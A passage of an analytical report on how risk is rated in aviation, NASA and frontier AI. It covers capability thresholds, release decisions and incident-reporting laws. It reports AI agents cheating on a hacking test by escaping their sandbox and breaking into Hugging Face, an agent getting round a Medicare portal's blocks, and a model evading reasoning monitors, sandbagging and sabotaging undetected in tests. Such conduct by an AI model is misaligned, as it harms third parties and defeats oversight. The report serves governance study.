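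Panels could instead let a single objector decide, which would catch more real dangers but also cause more false alarms. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a real danger and a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless change. If the panel acts on any single objection, it catches 97 per cent of the real dangers but also reacts to 40 per cent of the harmless changes. If it acts only when a majority objects, it almost never reacts to a harmless change, but it catches only about 5 per cent of the real dangers.

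These figures assume that the members think independently. Ten people who have all heard that drink bags leak will probably miss the same thing, whatever the voting rule.

One objection should be enough to start a closer look, though not to settle the rating. The FAA already does this for small local changes. A change's sponsor can ask technical experts and affected staff, by email if convenient, whether the change could create a hazard. If nobody thinks so, the sponsor records the reasons and a manager at district level or above signs the document. If anyone sees a possible hazard, the sponsor must convene a full panel.

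Organisations can also disagree. When a team includes people from several FAA organisations, agency-wide policy requires the team to use a common set of matrices unless all the organisations agree on another method. This prevents each organisation from choosing the matrix that gives the answer it prefers, but they may still interpret the same matrix differently.

If the FAA's air traffic organisation and another part of the agency disagree on a key safety issue, the organisation's director of safety policy has to be told. The director then decides whether the matter should go to mediation run by the FAA's safety management committee. This is a weakness, because the director works for one of the two sides. The other side can also approach the committee, since the FAA describes it as a resource for any organisation trying to coordinate a safety issue with another.

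NASA gives individuals a stronger right to dissent. Under its programme management requirements, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. If they file one, both sides write a joint document that states the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. If time is short, the two sides can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. A dissenter who loses can appeal, ultimately to NASA's Administrator.

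This process is meant to prevent the kind of failure that occurred the night before Challenger's launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F because the cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. After a private discussion, the company's managers overruled them and recommended a launch. The top officials who made the final decision didn't know that the engineers had objected. A formal dissent would have brought the objection to their attention.

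A dissent process would not have helped in March 1983, when the people responsible for the joint had agreed it was safe enough to fly. The process works only if someone disagrees and is willing to spend time and goodwill on a case they may lose. The argument over Starliner's return suggests that some people at NASA still found it hard to dissent.

### Who may accept the risk

A panel's rating can't determine how much risk is acceptable, even if every member agrees with it. Wall illustrates this with a forecast of what earthquakes will cost over 20 years. A decision-maker who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss should see a significant risk and look for ways to reduce it, while one whose threshold is above about 27.8 units should see no significant risk in the same forecast. Wall objects that risk matrices hide this choice because the person who coloured the boxes has already made it.

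Organisations deal with split panels by naming who decides. In US military programmes, the programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, a more senior executive must accept a serious one, and the service's head of acquisition must accept a high one. When people could be hurt, NASA also requires formal consent from those who will be exposed to the danger, or from their representatives. The manager must also accept the risk, and independent technical authorities must agree.

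The FAA makes the organisation that runs a service responsible for controlling its risks, because that organisation can change its procedures or stop operating. If a regulator lacks the legal power or an affordable way to reduce a risk to an acceptable level, it must record its analysis and reasons, use whatever powers it has, and keep monitoring the risk.

Decisions are hardest when a service is already running and the only controls for a high risk are temporary. In air traffic control, once the safety directorate has confirmed that the risk is high, the FAA requires the chief operating officer either to accept the temporary controls and the remaining risk or to stop the operation. The head of the directorate must also notify the independent oversight office in writing. Thirty days after the notice, the unit responsible has to do further analysis and develop a permanent plan to remove the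 hazard or reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The main strength of this procedure is that the chief operating officer can't keep the service running while waiting for more data without accepting the risk by name. The safety document must also include both the interim and the permanent measures, so a later reader can see which were meant to be temporary.

The procedure still depends on the rating, so if a panel trusts an untested control and rates the risk medium, nobody has to notify the chief operating officer. The unit that runs the service also supplies the evidence, and it may be reluctant to report something that could shut it down. The procedure sets a date for the permanent plan but not for completing the work, so an interim measure could stay in place for years if the permanent one is never funded.

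The FAA could close this last gap by making each acceptance expire, so that the chief operating officer had to sign again every few months to keep the service running. But repeated signatures alone are weak protection. Mulloy had to waive the launch constraint before every flight, and he did so six times. The notice to the oversight office may be worth more than the signature, because it informs people who neither made the decision nor run the service.

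## Rating an AI model before release

The AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can write software, explain laboratory work and, when connected to tools, carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Before releasing a new model, its developer can rate what a determined user could do with it without safeguards, or what that user could still do with them on. Nuclear analysts face the same choice and rate an accident both ways, first without filters and then with them.

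Most of the safeguards are software. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs called classifiers that watch for misuse, and limit who can use the most powerful features. A leading model may last only a few months before a newer one replaces it, so its safeguards seldom build up a long track record.

### Capability thresholds

The main developers begin by setting capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to make severe harm possible or more likely. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the FAA's top severity category starts at one death.

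| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
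| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes it about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

These levels combine likelihood and severity, which the FAA judges separately. For biology, OpenAI describes the risk at the High level as more frequent attacks with known agents, which is a change in likelihood. At the Critical level, it describes a new agent that could kill millions, which is a change in severity.

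Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, which should give it time to prepare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has thresholds too, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company argues for its assessment of how dangerous its models are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that the developers share the aim of not underestimating what a model can do.

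To avoid this, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its most powerful settings and the best supporting software. Car engineers similarly ignore a steering unit's built-in monitor when they rate its hazards. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, its testers may also need to retrain it, because an attacker could. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it.

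The tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Before OpenAI tracks an area closely, it must identify a plausible way for the harm to occur and be able to measure the relevant ability. A danger that nobody has imagined meets neither condition, much as an outcome that nobody can explain is left off an FAA worksheet.

OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers it understands less well. Two of them could undermine the rating. A model might deliberately do badly in tests (sandbagging) or work against its own safeguards. If testers suspect sandbagging, OpenAI tells them to work around it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

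### The two scores OpenAI dropped

OpenAI used to score models both with and without safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation score in each risk area, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Testers would first test versions of the model without safeguards, including some adapted for misuse, and then repeat the same tests on the version with safeguards.

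OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The pre-mitigation score determined how closely the company had to guard the model against theft. OpenAI (2025) described the release rule as still current in a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit.

The second run was weak because it tested the safeguards only against people who ask openly. Suppose a model can answer 80 out of 100 questions about making a weapon, and after safety training it refuses them all. Its score falls from 80 to zero, but a user who disguises the questions may still get most of the answers, because the training has hidden the knowledge without removing it.

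In April 2025 OpenAI abandoned this method, which it called "flawed". It now rates the model's capability without safeguards and assesses the safeguards in a separate report. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match safeguards to each, and choose a test and a pass mark for every safeguard. They then estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

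This is closer to the nuclear method than the two scores were, because passing a safeguard test cannot lower the capability rating. But OpenAI has no equivalent of the 25 rem guideline to define "sufficiently". The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides, and can do so without the group, although the board can reverse the decision.

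OpenAI changed the thresholds as well. In 2023, one way for a model to be rated Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which almost no test could have shown. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that year, said that the Critical thresholds seemed too high. The 2025 version instead requires success against many well-protected systems.

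One change in biology narrowed the Critical level. A model that helped anyone at all to make a known weapon would have been Critical in 2023, but the 2025 definition of Critical omits that condition. A reader comparing ratings from different years therefore needs to check which definitions applied.

### When the developer cannot rule it out

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive proof that ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer for its user, could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company still treated the model as High in biology and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

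A precautionary rating puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. Some people thought the Starliner decision should have worked the same way.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for a model called Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

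OpenAI also had reason for caution because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions that followed both events. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

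If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default for an unexplained failure, because staff act on the more severe interpretation when time runs out. But the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 per cent of the amount used by the activity it monitored.

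OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

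In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. The provisional rating had lasted less than four weeks, and the developer had restricted the model from the start.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra two days later, having judged its safeguards good enough. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use its advanced cybersecurity features, which OpenAI planned to offer more widely through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems.

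Restricting access also makes some organizations less safe. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing their own security flaws. A panel comparing release options should take into account the attacks that those defenders could have prevented, though nobody has a good estimate of the number.

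OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards against malicious users and against the model exceeding its instructions. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests written to get round its safety training, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

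The second result is encouraging, but even 100 independent tests would leave an upper bound of 3 per cent, and a company running many thousands of such tasks would want a much lower figure.

At release, OpenAI also disclosed that one safeguard, the monitoring of the model's written reasoning, had become weaker. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating intentions in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could do badly on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

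OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, a model that reveals less may receive fewer flags, so the tests in which OpenAI observed the model's actions are better evidence of improvement than the number of flags.

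OpenAI's rule for Critical models was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to such a model. In August 2026, OpenAI was still planning changes to the framework, while some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

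The company seems to have developed the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. It can argue that those controls were the missing standard, and that it delayed the rest of the work until it had them. But people under pressure to release a model should not also choose the pass mark. For the same reason, the nuclear thresholds are more useful when they are set before the plant is designed.

### Known weapons and novel ones

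Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. OpenAI draws roughly the same distinction between its High and Critical levels in biology.

Testers can support the first judgement by showing what the model did. The second is a claim about what the model cannot do, and a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. OpenAI decided that it could not make such a claim about Astra and cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed different abilities using different evidence, so their verdicts do not show which company was more cautious. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for novel weapons by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

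When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable, instead of relying only on threshold assessments.

The August report covers the danger of a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

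This rating gives partial credit in words. Readers can see that the conclusion depends more on the absence of hidden misalignment than on the strength of the safeguards. But people disagree about what "unlikely" means, and the claims are not independent. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which it lists as a possible limitation, its evidence about both hidden abilities and alignment could be wrong.

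### A trial with 153 novices

A developer that wants to know whether a model helps novices make a weapon could give it to novices and observe the results. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted a series of biology tasks related to making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

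In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. These numbers are too small to conclude that the models gave no useful help. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. Researchers would need about 640 participants, four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

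The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 30 per cent, for instance, a study of this size would almost certainly have detected it. That was useful to know about the models of 2025, but newer models could help more, and a determined attacker might have months to practise.

The result is also little help in rating severity, because an attack with a given virus is equally deadly however its maker learned the technique. A panel could use the trial to limit its estimate of how many more people might succeed, but not to remove the attack from the worksheet.

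### The EU's safety margin

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals directly with this kind of uncertainty. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

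Under the code, a developer estimates how probable and how severe each kind of harm would be, in numbers or in words. It defines levels of risk in advance and decides which are acceptable. When it compares the model with these levels, it must leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed something the model can already do, the safeguards fail, or users get round them. The developer must also make its safeguards robust enough to withstand people trying to defeat them.

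The code therefore lets developers count safeguards when rating a risk but requires them to include a margin for uncertainty, a requirement missing from most of the FAA's procedure. The code does not specify the size of the margin, so two developers with the same test results could choose different margins and both claim to have followed it.

OpenAI describes how it meets such legal requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. For example, in 2025 it removed persuasion from its own framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, but the legal framework covers harmful manipulation. The same model can be rated under one framework and not the other.

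### Where the engineering comparison breaks down

Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest part of a defence. Suppose an attacker repeatedly sends Astra disguised requests for help with a cyberattack, and each has an independent 8.5 per cent chance of avoiding a refusal. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent after ten attempts and 95 per cent after 34. In practice, repeated attempts give the classifiers more chances to detect the attacker, who may lose the account. But a clever attacker also learns from each refusal, so later attempts may have a higher chance of success.

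Once an attacker finds a method that works, other people can copy it. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, which therefore resembles a common-cause failure across all its users. Developers can correct every copy on their own servers at once, whereas aircraft manufacturers have to repair each aircraft. Developers lose that advantage if they publish the weights.

Testers can respond by searching for weaknesses as an attacker would. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had built an automated system to attack its own biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged that the system had met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways past the safeguards. A stronger test justifies giving the classifiers more credit, but it cannot show how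 they would perform against a method that neither the system nor the outsiders tried.

The hazard can also change after the assessment, because an AI model can become more capable when someone connects it to better software. OpenAI requires a new assessment if it makes a significant change, such as letting users retrain the model. It also watches for new techniques that outsiders develop, but it may learn of them only after people have started using them.

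No one has a failure rate for catastrophes caused by AI. A developer can count the dangerous requests it blocked but not those it failed to recognise, and does not know how many of its users would carry out an attack if the model helped them.

Developers can still borrow the FAA's practice of counting milder events. OpenAI suggests measuring how often hired attackers get past a safeguard, how many successful disguises appear in normal use, and how quickly staff fix them. These figures can show whether a safeguard is getting better or worse, but developers can't use them to calculate the probability of an attack that kills thousands of people, because the people who would attempt one may behave quite differently from hired attackers.

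These differences strengthen the case for rating a model without safeguards first. They also make it more urgent to rate the model again with safeguards, because almost every leading model will eventually cross a High threshold, and a manager will need a way to decide which to release.

### What critics have objected to

Some critics distrust the people making the ratings more than the method. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Whether it did matters because so much of the framework depends on judgement that a new team could apply the same thresholds to the same results and reach a different rating.

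Another weakness is OpenAI's rule on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, because a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can use a different model. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. But a nuclear plant does not get a higher dose limit because a neighbouring plant has no filters, and two developers that each treat the other's risk as already present could both end up with weaker protection.

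Anthropic removed a firmer commitment in version 3.0 of its policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on, and that the new policy's main principle was flexibility. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he discussed complaints by another critic, Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic no longer promised to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk.

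Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of costly choices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Mowshowitz accepted that these were very costly. They are evidence of the company's intentions, but they do not replace a rule for what to do when a rating is too uncertain. Mowshowitz also reported that METR had agreed the risk was low but questioned the method of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's agreement is only limited reassurance, because Anthropic may use the same method for a more dangerous model.

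In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. He believes that good choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubted that good operations and moderate caution would be enough for much more powerful ones. Test results from current models cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about how much safeguards will reduce the risks from models that do not exist yet.

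That month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The article is an AI-written summary in Swedish, so it is weak evidence for the details. The article also said that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

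### Safety cases

OpenAI has since adopted safety cases, a tool from older industries. It proposed using them for training in September 2026 and had introduced them by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

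The context matters because OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. During training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and gives the model no live internet access. When employees or customers use the model for real work, isolation becomes less practical and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

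A review at each stage should prevent a developer from assuming, without checking, that safety evidence from an earlier stage still applies. Good behavior in an isolated test does not show that a model will behave well with a customer's passwords. But the developer writes the safety case and can choose evidence that supports release. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a board committee. The safety case for a model that could kill thousands of people ought to go to someone outside the company who is free to reject it.

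## Rating an AI incident after it happens

Safety cases and capability thresholds deal with what a model might do. Once a model has done something nobody predicted, assessors can study the event, but they may not know why it happened or whether the fix will work. They can rate the harm the event caused, the harm it could have caused, or what it reveals about later systems.

Suppose a car with a new electronic brake rolls down a driveway and stops against a gatepost. The only harm is a dent, but the car could have killed someone on the pavement. If a software bug released the brake, every car with the same software may roll away too, which could matter more than the dent or the near miss.

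NASA rated Starliner's flight by the harm that was possible. Most laws on AI incidents look mainly at the harm done.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents improvised a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. The research organisation METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

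A month earlier, another internal OpenAI agent had been researching Australian medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the blocks. It read some internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server.

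| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took limited private data and some credentials | The agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records |
| Harm that was possible | Tampering with models and data that many developers download | Fairly limited, because the portal stood apart from the main Medicare system |
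| What it reveals | Agents on a hacking test may attack real companies and help one another do it | An agent on an ordinary research task may hack a website that refuses it |

The Hugging Face intrusion was worse than the Medicare incident in both actual and possible harm. But the Medicare incident may be the more worrying sign for later systems, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. The incident also went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI found it by August, in a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs, and the Australian government learned of it only from OpenAI.

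Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident's impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Both can be right, because Marles was describing the harm done and Albanese was objecting to an agent that persisted after being refused.

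Marles also said that the agent's visits to three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal". Information Age later reported that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the bodies involved, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The failed attempt did no harm, but two attempts are better evidence than one that the agent tends to behave this way.

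People also disagree about what the Hugging Face intrusion shows. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing it as a loss of control. She attributed the intrusion to faulty rewards for a task the agents had been directed to do, and said that few people understand the limits of sandboxes, the isolated computers on which agents run.

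If Khlaaf is right, developers should mainly fix the rewards and the isolation. If models have a broader tendency to exceed their instructions, later ones may find other ways to do so even after those fixes. The Medicare case is some evidence of a broader tendency, though rewards for finding answers could also explain it. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

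### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition depends on the result, a near miss does not count, whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

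Providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical software, must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, as Jones Walker (2025) explained. The duty begins once the provider establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. This suits new kinds of failure, because a provider can't delay its report until it fully understands the cause. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

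A separate duty covers general-purpose models such as OpenAI's, and the EU's code of practice sets out the details. Developers who sign the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They don't have to report a near miss on its own, but when they report a serious incident, they must include any related pattern of near misses and describe how their safeguards failed or how someone got round them.

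California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event.
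- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception are excluded.

Only the deception category covers near misses. Before passing the bill, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

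New York's legislature passed a broader definition in the RAISE Act in June 2025. A "safety incident" included a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the term "critical safety incident" and largely follows California's definition.

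*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. But New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that investigates slowly therefore gets more time. The incident report must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. This would be useful because both of the 2026 cases involved internal use.

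The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. Its 29 criteria are meant to help countries describe AI incidents in the same way. The OECD calls an event an incident if it leads to harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly do so, so a near miss is a hazard. (Engineers use the word differently.)

| Criterion | Does a near miss count? | Do safeguards affect the classification? |
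|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Only if they prevent the harm |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Not by itself, but a report must mention related ones | Only if they prevent the harm; a report must describe their failure |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer | Yes, deceiving the developer to get round them can count |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, with evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | Yes, a critical failure of controls can count |
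| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| OECD | Yes, as a hazard | Indirectly, since they can make harm implausible |

### The same events under each criterion

Applying these definitions to the two cases takes some judgement, because the published facts are incomplete and some of the definitions were not written for internal tests.

| Criterion | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
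|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's definition | Probably not serious, unless the intrusion seriously harmed property or exposed personal data | Not serious on the known facts |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, if the code covers an unreleased model | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | Very likely a safety incident | Arguable |
| New York, as amended | Probably not covered | Not covered |
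| OECD | An incident | A hazard, or a minor incident |

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The agents mostly broke through OpenAI's controls without needing to deceive anyone, though they disguised some of their messages, so someone could argue that the intrusion fits the law's deception category. An AI that breaks through controls without deception can be just as dangerous as one that lies.

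OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. If the incident had counted, the company would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's rule, by 17 August under the EU code and by 27 August under California's law. It sent its email on 10 September, after all three deadlines.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. A legal deadline for developers would not have shortened that nine-day delay.

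### Proposals to count near misses

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to cover "potential serious incidents", including conduct that could bypass a third party's security (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Both the 2026 cases would probably meet that description. Developers would have to report many more events, most of which might be harmless, but regulators could see a pattern before the first serious accident.

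Australia may go further. In November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One was to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under such a rule, a developer would have to report what its model did even if nobody was hurt.

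Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's access to the portal broke no current Australian law and that Albanese called it minor. Yet his government responded with plans for a new regulator and possible criminal penalties. That response is hard to justify by the harm done, but it is reasonable if the incident shows what more capable agents might do.

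The reporting duty does not exist yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no rule or start date. Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that reporting is voluntary for now and that they would welcome a reporting law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

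Head Topics also reported that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report promptly. This seems wise, because a developer has to search its own records to find most of these events, and it may search less carefully if it expects a fine for each one.

### Credit for safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI left out some of its usual safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion because it wanted to learn what the models could do. In August it argued that those safeguards would have made a large difference. It said the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. It also claimed that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

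Someone rating the harm done should ignore both claims, because the safeguards were not in place during the incident. The claims are more relevant to what the incident reveals about the models customers use. But they are also claims about untested controls, since OpenAI made them after studying the incident. OpenAI had used what it learned from the intrusion to improve its investigators' monitor. If it also used those lessons to improve the deployed monitor, that monitor's success on the July records is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack.

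Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when so many agents are running. It would cut the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack to about seven. The real number could be zero, because many agents joined only after reading messages from others. It could also be higher, because a single successful agent can tell the rest how it got out.

Outside investigators could check only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look at events between 7 and 13 July. But the agents had started leaving messages for one another in May, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

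### Restarting before the fix is proven

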